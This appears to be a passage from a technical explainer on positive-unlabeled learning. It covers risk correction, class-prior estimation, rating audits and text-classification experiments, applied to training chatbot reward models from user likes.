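Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The training data consisted of 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits, and the network had more than 500 times as many parameters as labeled examples. The estimated loss on the training data fell below zero. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels, but by the end of training it did worse.

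### Putting a floor under the loss

Since the loss on bad responses cannot be negative, Kiryo and colleagues stop the estimate of it at zero:

R_nn = πG⁺ + max{0, U⁻ − πG⁻}.

For the network that memorized the likes, this gives 0 instead of −60%. But zero is still the lowest possible value, so the floor alone does not make a memorizing network look worse than a good one. The training algorithm has to keep the network from getting there:

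1. Divide the liked responses and the pool into small batches.
2. In each batch, compute the difference U⁻ − πG⁻.
3. If the difference is at least −β, take an ordinary training step on the full PU risk.
4. If it is below −β, take a step that raises the difference, with the step size multiplied by γ.

The tolerance β (unrelated to the β that sets penalty strength in preference optimization) allows for batches whose estimate falls below zero by chance. Setting β = 0 allows no tolerance, and at the maximum β the algorithm simply minimizes the uncorrected PU risk. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 throughout.

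Other researchers have applied the floor to reward learning. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) set it at −β instead of zero in a loss for training robots, and Ma and colleagues keep it at zero in their loss for personalizing language models. As written, both formulas only switch off the gradient of the difference when the difference falls below the floor, whereas step 4 reverses that gradient.

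The floor introduces a bias because it can only raise the estimate. Kiryo and colleagues proved that for a fixed classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows, as long as the classifier's loss on bad examples stays above some positive value.

Kiryo and colleagues then trained deep networks on four datasets: two of images, one of newsgroup posts and one of numerical features. Each run had 1,000 labeled positives and used all the training data as the unlabeled pool. Networks trained with the uncorrected PU risk overfitted on all four datasets, and adding the floor fixed this. The floored version also beat ordinary supervised training on three datasets and roughly matched it on the newsgroup posts. But the supervised networks had only about 250 to 560 labeled negatives, a number they chose because theory suggested that PU learning could outperform supervised learning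 under those conditions.

Kiryo and colleagues also gave the algorithm wrong values of π, from 20% too low to 20% too high. Values that were too low generally hurt performance more than values that were too high. On three of the datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked as well as the true value or better. They suggest that a higher π makes the floor take effect more often, which reduces overfitting.

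Du Plessis and colleagues had already worked out how a wrong prior distorts the simplified PU risk. If π is the true share of good responses and π̂ is the developer's estimate, training gives mistakes on good responses a weight of 2π̂ − π and mistakes on bad ones a weight of 1 − π. In the log of 10,000, where π is 0.6, an estimate of 0.5 gives both groups a weight of 0.4, as if half of the responses were good. An estimate of 0.3 gives mistakes on good responses no weight, so rejecting every response minimizes the risk. Errors in the estimate matter less when most responses are good. If π is 0.95 and the developer uses 0.90, training proceeds as if the share were 0.944.

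### When likes and a pool beat complete labels

The comparison with supervised training raises the question of when a developer should prefer a large unlabeled pool to a few known bad responses. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on how far each method's result can lie from the best classifier of its type. Let n₊ be the number of known good examples, n₋ the number of known bad ones and n_u the size of the pool. Up to a common factor, the bounds are

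- with good and bad labels: π/√n₊ + (1 − π)/√n₋
- with good labels and a pool: 2π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u

The PU bound is lower when π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋. The known good examples count twice in PU learning because they are also used to estimate the loss on bad ones.

With 600 likes, a pool of 10,000 and π = 0.6, the PU bound is lower than the supervised bound if the developer has at most 134 known bad responses. An unlimited pool would raise that number only to 266, because the number of likes would still limit the subtraction's precision. If 90% of the responses were good, eight known bad ones would be enough to make the supervised bound lower, even against an unlimited pool. An unrated pool is therefore a poor substitute for known bad responses when most of the policy's responses are already good.

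*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* provides a realistic test case, with 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes on 27,587 comments. If the upvotes and downvotes were random samples of the good and bad comments, respectively, the error bound for positive-unlabeled (PU) learning would be lower than the bound for learning from both kinds of votes only if fewer than about 49% of all comments were good.

Niu and colleagues checked the condition on artificial data with 45 positive and 5 negative examples, and on nine public datasets with 25 positive and 5 negative examples. The methods' error rates crossed close to where the theory predicted. But the theory compares upper bounds on error, so a method with a smaller bound can still have a higher error. It also assumes that the model's capacity to fit noise shrinks steadily as the data grow. Kiryo and colleagues point out that this assumption is indispensable,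 and that very flexible models can violate it.

### The whole log or the leftovers

The derivation assumes that a share π of the pool is good. This holds if the pool is a separate random draw (the case-control scenario) or a complete log that includes the liked responses. It fails if the developer removes the liked responses and uses only the rest, of which 57.4% are good instead of 60%.

The formula for leftovers follows from one more substitution. Let L⁻ be the average of ℓ(r, 0) over the leftovers and c the constant propensity. Likes make up a share cπ of the whole log, so

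U⁻ = cπG⁻ + (1 − cπ)L⁻,

and the PU risk becomes

R = πG⁺ + (1 − cπ)L⁻ − (1 − c)πG⁻.

The classifier from the running example accepts 5,120 of the 9,400 leftovers, so L⁻ is about 0.545. The adjusted formula gives the correct 20% (0.12 + 0.512 − 0.432). The original formula, with the leftovers in place of the full pool, gives 18.5%, and would give 9.7% if users liked half of the good responses instead of a tenth. Using the leftovers this way hardly matters for a chatbot whose users react to one message in a thousand, but it matters when annotators have marked a large part of the good responses.

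Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived this adjustment in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* and found that many earlier comparisons had ignored the problem. They also showed that a developer can get exactly the same result without the new formula by adding the marked positives back to the pool whenever the loss on the pool is computed.

They tested the fix on images, with some of the positive labels hidden at random. These are the accuracies when they chose settings without using any negative labels:

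| | Leftovers only | Positives put back |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first grouping of classes: PU risk | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| The same, with floor | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second grouping: PU risk | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| The same, with floor | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNette, first grouping: PU risk | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| The same, with floor | 75.6% | 76.5% |

Without the fix, accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives rose, because removing more positives changed the pool more. With the fix applied, the floor made little difference, perhaps because Wang, Wu and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out data, which can end training before the plain PU risk overfits. None of the seventeen methods in their benchmark was best on every dataset and measure.

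Putting the liked responses back in the pool does not help if they are an unrepresentative sample of the good responses. G⁺ and G⁻ are then wrong in either kind of pool, and the loss needs weights based on each response's propensity.

### Adding some known bad responses

Many products have a thumbs-down button, so the developer may have some bad ratings alongside the likes and the pool. The loss on bad responses then has two estimates: a direct one from the complaints, (1 − π)B⁻, and an indirect one from the subtraction, U⁻ − πG⁻. Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, average the two. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the direct estimate, the positive-negative-unlabeled (PNU) risk is

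R_PNU = πG⁺ + w(1 − π)B⁻ + (1 − w)(U⁻ − πG⁻).

Setting w to 1 gives ordinary supervised training, and setting it to 0 gives the PU risk. Values in between can give a more precise estimate than either. Sakai and colleagues worked out the best weight for an unlimited pool and a loss whose values for the two labels add up to 1. Suppose the developer has 600 likes and 50 complaints, and wants to estimate the error of a classifier that accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. The best w is about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the rated responses alone and 2.0 for the likes and the pool.

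With more than 266 complaints in this example, the developer does better to reverse the subtraction, using the pool and the complaints to estimate the loss on good responses, and then average that estimate with the direct one from the likes. Sakai and colleagues include both directions of subtraction in their method and choose between them according to the data.

They compared their method with five existing methods for partly labeled data on sixteen datasets, using 10 or 50 labeled examples and 300 unlabeled ones. Their method was the best, or statistically tied with the best, in 23 of 32 cases, compared with 13 for the strongest existing method. It did better than PNU learning on a dataset where the two classes were clearly separated, but worse where they overlapped heavily. These experiments used small models with known priors, not neural networks.

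A flexible network can overfit the PNU risk too. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (2018) describes a floor of zero for the risk's combined estimate of the loss on bad examples, w(1 − π)B⁻ + (1 − w)(U⁻ − πG⁻).

The direct estimate is right only if the complaints are a random sample of the bad responses. If users complain about rude answers but overlook subtle factual errors, B⁻ measures mainly how the reward model scores rude answers. A lower w reduces this error because the subtraction covers all bad responses in the pool, including the kinds nobody reports.

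## How many unrated outputs are good, and how can a correction be checked?

Calculating the PU risk requires the class prior π, which the number of likes alone does not determine. Features of the responses narrow the range of possible values, but identifying a single value requires a further assumption.

### Why the likes do not determine π

Suppose the log contains three kinds of response: quick lookups, advice and long reports. All of the quick lookups are good, but only some of the advice and long reports are. Users like one in ten of the good responses, whatever the kind.

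| | Likes | All responses | Share of all responses ÷ share of likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 180 (30%) | 1,800 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Advice | 300 (50%) | 4,200 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Long reports | 120 (20%) | 4,000 (40%) | 2.00 |

Here 1,800 lookups, 3,000 pieces of advice and 1,200 reports are good, so π is 0.6. But the table would look the same if half as many responses of each kind were good, making π 0.3, and users liked one good response in five. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general argument that moving any fraction of the good responses into the bad group produces another split that fits the same data.

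The data do set an upper limit on π. Under random labeling, 30% of the good responses are lookups, because 30% of the likes are. If π were 0.7, the log would have to contain 2,100 good lookups, but it has only 1,800 lookups in total. The highest possible π is therefore 0.6, the smallest ratio in the last column.

This ceiling is π divided by the highest probability of being good among all kinds of response, so it equals π only if some kind of response is always good. If π is 0.6 and the best kind is good 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.6/0.9, or about 67%.

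Bekker and Davis list several assumptions that make π identifiable. The strictest is that good and bad examples never overlap. A weaker assumption is also enough, namely that some region, defined by a few feature values or a more complicated function, contains only good examples. The weakest is irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of bad examples not be a mixture that includes the distribution of good ones.

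*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails if every example has at least a small, fixed chance of being negative. This is plausible for a chatbot, since even a correct lookup may answer a question the user did not mean to ask. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the few methods that don't assume irreducibility still have limitations.

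Uneven labeling can also put the ceiling below the true value. If users were twice as likely to like a good lookup as the average good response, lookups would make up 60% of the likes, and the ceiling would fall to 0.18/0.6 = 0.3.

### Estimating π with a classifier

Real logs are not sorted into kinds, so estimators use a classifier's scores instead. Elkan and Noto train a model to predict which responses have likes, then average its predictions over held-out liked responses. If good and bad responses never overlap, every liked response is certain to be good, so its chance of a like is the propensity c. The average then estimates c, and dividing the overall like rate by c gives π.

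When the groups overlap, this estimate of π is too high. In the example, a perfect predictor predicts a 10% chance of a like for lookups, 7.1% for advice and 3% for reports. Its average prediction over the liked responses is 7.2%, so the estimate of π is 0.06/0.072, or about 84%. Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest prediction instead of the average. That would give the correct 60% here, because it only requires one kind of response that is always good. They preferred the average because a single prediction is much noisier.

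*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes the same upward bias in methods that match the distribution of positives to the pool as closely as possible. As a remedy, it cites a penalty that excludes any prior under which the number of good examples in some region would exceed the total number of examples there.

Elkan and Noto's own tests had little overlap. On artificial data, with a validation set of just 20 labeled examples, they estimated c as 0.1928 when the true value was 0.2. On the protein records, all ten of their estimates were within 0.15% of 0.876, the best value they could compute from the true labels.

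Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, proposed a method that tolerates overlap as long as the highest-scoring responses are nearly all good. They call it Best Bin Estimation (BBE):

1. Train a classifier to tell liked responses from the pool, keeping some of both aside.
2. For each possible cut-off, find the share of held-out likes that score above it, q_like, and the share of the held-out pool that does, q_pool.
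3. Compute the ratio q_pool/q_like, which is an estimate of π from the responses above that cut-off.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, which is larger when few likes score above the cut-off.
5. Choose the cut-off with the lowest total, and report its ratio without the margin.

The ratio equals π + (1 − π) · q_bad/q_like, where q_bad and q_like are the shares of bad and liked responses above the cut-off, so any bad responses there push the estimate up. If some cut-off has good responses above it but no bad ones, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of held-out likes or pool responses, whichever is smaller. The scores do not need to be accurate probabilities.

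When there are few likes, the margin can change which cut-off BBE selects. Suppose the developer holds out half of the log, or 300 likes and 5,000 responses, and uses a 90% confidence level. A cut-off that admits only lookups has a ratio of 0.60 and a margin of 0.33, for a total of 0.93. One that also admits advice has a ratio of 0.75 and a margin of 0.12, for a total of 0.87. BBE selects the second cut-off because its total is lower, and returns 75%. With twice as much data, it would select the first and return 60%.

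A large network can memorize the unlabeled good responses as bad, which distorts the top scores. Garg and colleagues therefore combined BBE with a training procedure called TEDⁿ (Transform-Estimate-Discard). The classifier first warms up by training on the likes against the whole pool. Each round then estimates π with BBE, sets aside that share of the pool, choosing the responses scored most likely to be good, and trains the classifier on the likes against the rest.

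They tested the estimators on datasets where the true share was 50%. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Task and model | Elkan–Noto | BBE | TEDⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews, BERT | 12 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9, small network | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Two groups of CIFAR-10 images, ResNet | 19.2 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Dogs or cats, ResNet | 22.6 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
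| Two groups of CIFAR-10 images, small network | 37.2 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

The first two methods had an advantage because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training them. Even so, the errors ranged from about one point to more than twenty, depending on how well the model could separate the classes. Classifying film reviews is the closest of these tasks to judging a chatbot's answers, but telling praise from complaint is probably easier than telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

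Newer work has improved the statistics but still needs assumptions. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that the errors of its estimate of π approach a normal distribution as the data grow, but the proof assumes random labeling. Like many earlier papers, *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes π is known, and it suggests estimating π separately when it is not.

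### Rating a random sample

The developer can instead pay people to rate a random sample of the unrated responses. If 115 of 200 are good, the estimated share of good responses is 57.5%, with a standard error of √(0.575 × 0.425/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way.

This audit covers only the unrated responses. With the likes added, the prior for the whole log is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.575 = 60%, with an interval of about 54% to 66%. Dividing the like rate by this prior gives an average propensity of 0.10 (interval about 0.09 to 0.11).

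The audit doesn't require a purely good region or random labeling, but it does require a random sample, which rules out using conversations picked because users reported them or staff found them interesting. Raters should also apply the same standard that users apply when they like a response. If users like friendly answers but raters check facts, the audit measures the share of accurate responses instead of the share that users would like.

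Rater errors matter most when nearly all responses are good. Suppose raters wrongly reject 10% of good responses and wrongly approve 10% of bad ones. When 57.4% of the responses are good, these errors mostly cancel, so the audit gives about 56%. If 90% were good, the audit would give 82%.

Kobayashi and colleagues had such data for chest X-rays. Radiologists found atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 21 of 213 cases whose reports did not mention it. That is 9.9%, with a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points if the cases were a random sample.

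An audit can also expose uneven labeling. If BBE on a large log gives 30% and the audit gives 60%, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because BBE is usually biased upward. A more likely explanation is that users like some kinds of good response much more readily than others.

The audit identifies bad responses, so the developer could use supervised training on the rated responses alone instead of PU learning. The error bounds from Niu and colleagues suggest when to do so. With 600 likes, a pool of 10,000 and π = 0.6, an audit of 200 adds about 115 good responses and 85 bad ones, and PU learning still has the lower bound. The bounds cross at about 400 audit ratings. If 90% of responses were good, the bounds would favor supervised training after an audit of 200.

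Du Plessis and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of marked and unlabeled examples, their error bound for PU learning is at most 2√2 times the bound for the same total number of fully labeled examples. These bounds shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so about an eighth as many fully labeled examples would give a similar bound. A few hundred ratings can therefore be more useful than a much larger set of likes and unrated responses.

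The developer can use the same ratings to estimate π and to train the reward model, for example with the PNU risk. But ratings used in training can't serve as an independent test of that model, so the developer should keep some out of training.

### What a wrong prior does to the reward model

Let π′ be the prior that the developer uses and π the true one. The PU risk with the wrong prior is π′G⁺ + U⁻ − π′G⁻. Subtracting the correct version leaves

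estimated risk − true risk = (π′ − π)(G⁺ − G⁻).

If a reward model recognizes most good responses, its loss on them is lower when they are labeled good (G⁺) than when they are labeled bad (G⁻), so a prior that is too high makes the model look better than it is. If the model rejects most good responses, the same error makes it look worse than it is.

| | True error | Estimate with π′ = 0.7 | Estimate with π′ = 0.3 |
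|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of good, 20% of bad | 20% | 14% | 38% |
| Accepts everything | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 60% | 70% | 30% |

A high prior thus favors reward models that give high scores, and a low one favors models that give low scores. With the yes/no loss, G⁺ − G⁻ equals the negative of the average reward of the good responses, so overestimating π adds a bonus during training for raising the scores of liked responses, and underestimating it adds a penalty.

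The effect on individual scores follows from minimizing the loss separately for each kind of response. With enough data, the predicted chance that a response is good becomes

(π′/π) · P(y = 1 | x).

Labeling every unrated output in the log as negative is the extreme case, in which π′ equals the like rate, 0.06, and every probability is multiplied by 0.1. A prior of 0.5 is a milder error of the same kind. It lowers 90% to 75% and 99% to 82.5%, which keeps the order correct but shrinks the log-odds gap between them from 2.40 to 0.45.

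With a prior of 0.7, the formula instead gives a probability above 100% for any response whose true chance of being good is above 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. No score can represent such a probability, so training keeps raising the scores of all these responses until the floor or another limit stops it. The reward model then cannot reliably rank the best responses.

Kiryo and colleagues found that overestimating the prior was less harmful than underestimating it, but they measured errors at a fixed cut-off. Best-of-n sampling from a strong policy depends on the order of the best answers, so a slightly low prior may be safer there.

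The audit of 200 responses is precise enough for many purposes. If the true prior is 60% and the developer uses either end of the interval, training with a loss that counts mistakes proceeds as if 54% or 65% of responses were good, according to du Plessis and colleagues' formula. More complicated corrections need more audits. Kobayashi and colleagues' version of DPO, for example, uses a separate prior for each disease subtype. Xu and Denil's loss for robots also depends on the prior.

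### Choosing a model without known bad responses

Even with a good estimate of π, the developer has to choose a method, its settings and when to stop training. Wang, Wu and colleagues observed that many PU methods rely on a validation set with negative labels for these choices. They object that PU learning is meant for cases without such labels, and that anyone who had them could train on them directly.

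Their benchmark compares seventeen methods on four datasets: two of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette), one of handwritten digits (USPS) and one of letters described by 16 numerical features (Letter). They divided the classes of each dataset into positive and negative in two ways, which gave eight tasks. For each method, they tried ten random settings on each of three data splits and chose the best version using measures that need only positive and unlabeled examples.

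One measure is proxy accuracy:

2π · (share of held-out likes accepted) + (share of the held-out pool rejected).

On average, this proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π, so the model with the highest expected proxy accuracy is also the most accurate. The classifier that accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones scores 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.44 = 1.4, which is its accuracy of 0.8 plus π = 0.6. If the held-out likes came from the same log as the pool, the pool must include them. A wrong π distorts the comparison just as it distorts training.

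The other measure, proxy AUC, is the chance that a random liked response outranks a random response from the pool. If the pool response is good, which happens with probability π, the liked one wins half the time on average. Hence

proxy AUC = (1 − π) · AUC + π/2.

The developer can compare models by proxy AUC without knowing π, but proxy AUC doesn't show where to set a cut-off. On the first CIFAR-10 task, a method called VPU was 84.9% accurate when Wang, Wu and colleagues selected settings by proxy accuracy, 65.7% when they used proxy AUC and 85.8% when they used true labels. Its AUC was about 92% to 93% in all three cases. So proxy AUC is the natural choice for a reward model that ranks answers, and proxy accuracy for one that filters them.

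Some methods did much worse without negative labels in the validation set. Holistic-PU, which uses the trend of an example's scores during training, was 81.8% accurate on the first CIFAR-10 task when validated with true labels, but only 50.2% accurate when validated with proxy accuracy, which needs no negative labels. Half of the test images were positive, so guessing would have done about as well.

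The table shows the accuracy of six methods on three of the eight tasks, with settings chosen by proxy accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, first grouping | ImageNette, second grouping | Letter, first grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PU risk (2015), positives put back | 85.9% | 72.6% | 92.2% |
| PU risk with floor (2017), positives put back | 85.5% | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| CVIR, from Garg and colleagues (2021) | 85.5% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
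| Dist-PU (2022), positives put back | 87.1% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Holistic-PU (2023) | 50.2% | 56.1% | 85.8% |
| GLWS (2024) | 84.5% | 75.6% | 85.9% |

Of the seventeen methods in the table, the oldest did best on this Letter task and was about a point behind the best on this CIFAR-10 task. Dist-PU, which trains a model to accept a share of the pool equal to the known prior, did best on CIFAR-10 but was among the worst on the other two tasks.

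In the benchmark, Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested more methods with the marked positives put back in the pool, to correct what they call internal label shift. This calibration raised VPU's accuracy on the first ImageNette task from 56.4% to 77.5%. They report consistent improvements, but accuracy sometimes fell, as it did for Dist-PU on the first Letter task, from 77.1% to 67.7%.

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares 18 methods on eight datasets, in 2,880 evaluations, and also varies how often and how unevenly positives are labeled. Wang, Wu and colleagues criticize it for assuming a validation set with true labels. Their benchmark uses small datasets and hides labels at random, so it does not show how the methods or the proxy measures perform when labeling is uneven.

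That limitation matters for a chatbot. If users click "like" more often on warm answers, the held-out likes are as biased toward warmth as the training likes, and both proxies will give higher scores to a reward model that has learned to reward warmth. Ratings of randomly sampled responses don't have this bias, and relatively few are needed. If the reward model's true AUC is 0.8, testing it on the audit's 115 good and 85 bad responses gives a standard error of about 0.03. To estimate proxy AUC with the same precision, the developer would have to hold out all 600 likes and the pool of 10,000, leaving no likes for training.

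## What has text classification shown about unlabeled examples?

Researchers have tested methods for unlabeled examples on text for more than twenty years. In a typical experiment they take documents with known topics, hide some of the positive labels and check how well a classifier does without them. They usually report the F-score,

F = 2pr/(p + r),

where precision p is the share of accepted documents that really are positive, and recall r is the share of positive documents that the classifier accepts. The F-score is low if either one is low. All F-scores below are percentages.

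### Finding reliable negatives first

The early methods worked in two steps. They searched the unlabeled documents for some that were almost certainly negative, then trained a classifier on those and the marked positives. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, found the negatives with the help of "spies":

1. Move 10% of the marked positives, the spies, into the unlabeled set.
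2. Train a classifier to tell the remaining marked positives from this mixture.
3. Choose a threshold that most of the spies score above.
4. Treat the unlabeled documents below the threshold as likely negatives.
5. Return the spies to the positives and train again, re-estimating the labels of all the unlabeled documents after each round.

The method, called S-EM, uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence about the topic. The researchers built 30 datasets from newsgroup posts and university web pages and measured how well each classifier found the positives hidden in the unlabeled set. These are the average F-scores:

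| Share of positives hidden | Hidden positives in the unlabeled set | Naive negative labeling | S-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 18% | 43.9 | 76.6 |
| 44% | 8% | 60.7 | 76.9 |
| 33% | 12% | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| 17% | 5% | 72.1 | 73.6 |

Treating unlabeled documents as negative did great harm when most positives were hidden among them, but little when few were. This harm can be hard to see from accuracy alone. On one dataset, a classifier trained this way was 91.1% accurate but had an F-score of 4.9. Only 400 of the 4,400 unlabeled documents were positive, so rejecting all of them would have been 90.9% accurate.

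In *PEBL*, first published in 2002, Yu, Han and Chang listed every feature that was more common in the web pages marked as positive than in the unlabeled ones. They treated the unlabeled pages with none of these features as strong negatives. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups by the widest possible margin, on the positives and the strong negatives. They added the unlabeled pages that the SVM rejected to the negatives and trained a new SVM, repeating this until the SVM rejected no more pages.

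To classify student pages, PEBL used 1,052 marked pages and 4,093 unlabeled ones. At the cut-off where precision equals recall, both were 94.7%, compared with 94.9% for an SVM trained with hand-picked negatives and 61.1% for an SVM trained on the positives alone. But errors can accumulate in PEBL, because a positive page mistakenly added to the negatives in one round stays there. On some classes the results peaked partway through and then declined, and without known negatives a developer cannot tell when to stop.

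### Making errors on unlabeled documents cheaper

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2003), in *Building Text Classifiers Using Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, compared sixteen two-step methods and proposed a simpler alternative, the biased SVM. It counts every unlabeled document as negative but penalizes errors on these documents less. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C₊ · (total error on marked documents) + C₋ · (total error on unlabeled documents).

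Here w holds the word weights, and keeping it small widens the margin. A document's error is how far it falls short of the correct side of the margin. The researchers tried values of C₊ from 10 to 200 times C₋.

Like du Plessis and colleagues' simplified PU risk, this method treats unlabeled examples as negative but weights the examples differently. It uses the hinge loss, which the same researchers later found unsuitable when most examples are positive. That problem did not arise in the newsgroup tests, where only about one post in twenty was positive.

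The F-score cannot guide the choice of C₊ and C₋, because computing precision requires known negatives. Lee and Liu, in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, had proposed a substitute. If a is the share of all documents that the classifier accepts, then p = πr/a, so

pr/π = r²/a.

We can estimate a classifier's recall, r, from the held-out marked documents, and the fraction of documents it labels positive, a, from the whole held-out set. The product of precision and recall is πr²/a, where π is the fraction of documents that are actually positive. Since π is the same for every classifier, the one with the highest r²/a also has the highest product of precision and recall.

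The tests used ten Reuters news categories and twenty newsgroups, taking each in turn as the positive class. The table gives average F-scores on new documents. Roc-SVM is a two-step method that compares each unlabeled document with an average positive and an average unlabeled one.

| | Reuters, 30% of positives marked | Reuters, 70% marked | Newsgroups, 30% marked | Newsgroups, 70% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
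| Naive Bayes, unlabeled as negative | 69.9 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| S-EM | 65.9 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| PEBL | 25.0 | 82.4 | 20.1 | 71.5 |
| Roc-SVM | 78.0 | 83.4 | 64.4 | 74.6 |
| Biased SVM | 78.5 | 85.6 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| SVM with full labels | 87.0 | 87.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Of the methods trained without full labels, the biased SVM did best in all four settings. S-EM did slightly worse than naive negative labeling, which it had clearly beaten in 2002. One reason is that there were fewer mislabeled positives to correct. With 30% of the positives marked, only about 3.6% of the unlabeled newsgroup posts were hidden positives. Liu and colleagues add that S-EM assumes each class covers a single topic, whereas the negatives here came from many topics.

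The harm also depended on the classifier. Naive Bayes scored only 67.0 on Reuters and 70.9 on the newsgroups with full labels, so the hidden positives barely lowered its scores. An ordinary SVM that counted the unlabeled documents as negative did so poorly that the researchers left out its scores. Yu and colleagues explain that an SVM's boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, so a few wrong labels can move the boundary.

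### The protein records

Elkan and Noto replaced the search for weights with a formula. They include each unlabeled example twice, once as a positive with weight w(x) and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x). The weight is the probability that the example is positive given that it has no mark:

w(x) = [(1 − c)/c] · [g(x)/(1 − g(x))],

where g(x) is the predicted chance of a mark and c is the constant propensity. In the log of 10,000 responses, where c is 0.1, a response that is 90% likely to be good has g = 0.09. If nobody liked it, it counts as 89% good and 11% bad.

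On the protein records, the four methods compared as follows:

| | F-score | Trainings needed per test |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | 94.7 | 1 |
| Each unlabeled record counted twice | 94.2 | 2 |
| Predicted probabilities divided by c | 93.1 | 1 |
| Biased SVM | 92.8 | 621 |

Counting the unlabeled records twice gave a result within half a point of that from full labels. At a cut-off that allowed 100 false positives, this method missed 7.6% of the positive records and the biased SVM missed 9.6%. The hidden positives were real omissions from a specialized database, rather than records whose labels had been removed at random. But there were few of them, so this was an easy test.

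### Labels missing inside a text

When annotators mark the names of people and places in a text, any name they overlook becomes a negative example. In *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, Li, Liu and Shi (2020) separated two harms from these missing labels. The model has fewer positive examples to learn from, and it is also trained to treat real names as ordinary text.

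They removed a share m of the labels at random from two annotated datasets. They then trained each model once in the usual way, giving an F-score of F(m), and once with the removed names left out of the loss, giving F*(m). The two harms are

- from having fewer labels: [F*(0) − F*(m)]/F*(0)
- from false negatives: [F*(m) − F(m)]/F*(m)

False negatives caused most of the harm, even when few labels were missing. Pretraining reduced the harm from having fewer labels. With 80% of the labels removed, this harm was about half as large for BERT, a pretrained language model, as for a network without pretraining.

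Real annotators don't know which names they missed, so Li, Liu and Shi train on only a random sample of the negatives. A sentence of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 possible phrases, and they use about 0.35n of the unmarked ones. For a sentence of 20 words, that means 7 of about 210 phrases, so a missed name has only a 3% chance of being among them. These are the F-scores on CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of news text:

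| Labels removed | BERT, all unmarked text as negative | BERT, sampled negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| 40% | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 89.2 |
| 60% | 63.8 | 87.7 |

The second model also scores whole phrases instead of single words, but the small difference in the first row suggests that this matters little.

The gain probably comes from raising the scores relative to the cut-off. Suppose some phrases are certain to be names, but 60% of the labels are missing. These phrases are labeled only 40% of the time, so a model trained on all the text rejects them. Keeping a random one in thirty of the unlabeled phrases changes the odds from 40:60 to 40:2, so the model accepts them. As with the zeros in a log of likes, random sampling raises all the scores but does not change their order. It would therefore help a developer who filters responses at a fixed cut-off, but not one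 who picks the best of n.

*Rethinking Negative Sampling for Handling Missing Entity Annotations* (2021) later found that the sample should contain few missed names and should consist of negatives for which the model's predictions are still uncertain. *Constraint Multi-class Positive and Unlabeled Learning for Distantly Supervised Named Entity Recognition* (2025) instead applies PU learning to names that software has labeled using an existing knowledge source.

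*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied real omissions in DocRED, a dataset of relations stated in Wikipedia articles, such as who produced a song. A document has about 38,000 possible relations, so the annotators checked only candidates suggested by a knowledge base and an early model. Tan and colleagues had newer models suggest more candidates, asked people to check them and added relations that followed logically. The average number of relations per evaluation document rose from 12.3 to 34.7, so about 65% had been missing.

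They then trained the same model on different versions of the data and tested it on the corrected labels:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.1 | 32.1 | 47.6 |
| Original labels, 10% of the negatives | 78.0 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Corrected labels | 89.8 | 69.4 | 78.3 |

On DocRED, sampling the negatives closed about half of the gap between the original and the corrected labels, compared with about four fifths in the test on names with 60% of the labels removed. The tasks differ, but the smaller improvement may be partly because DocRED's omissions were not random. They were the relations that both the knowledge base and the early model had missed.

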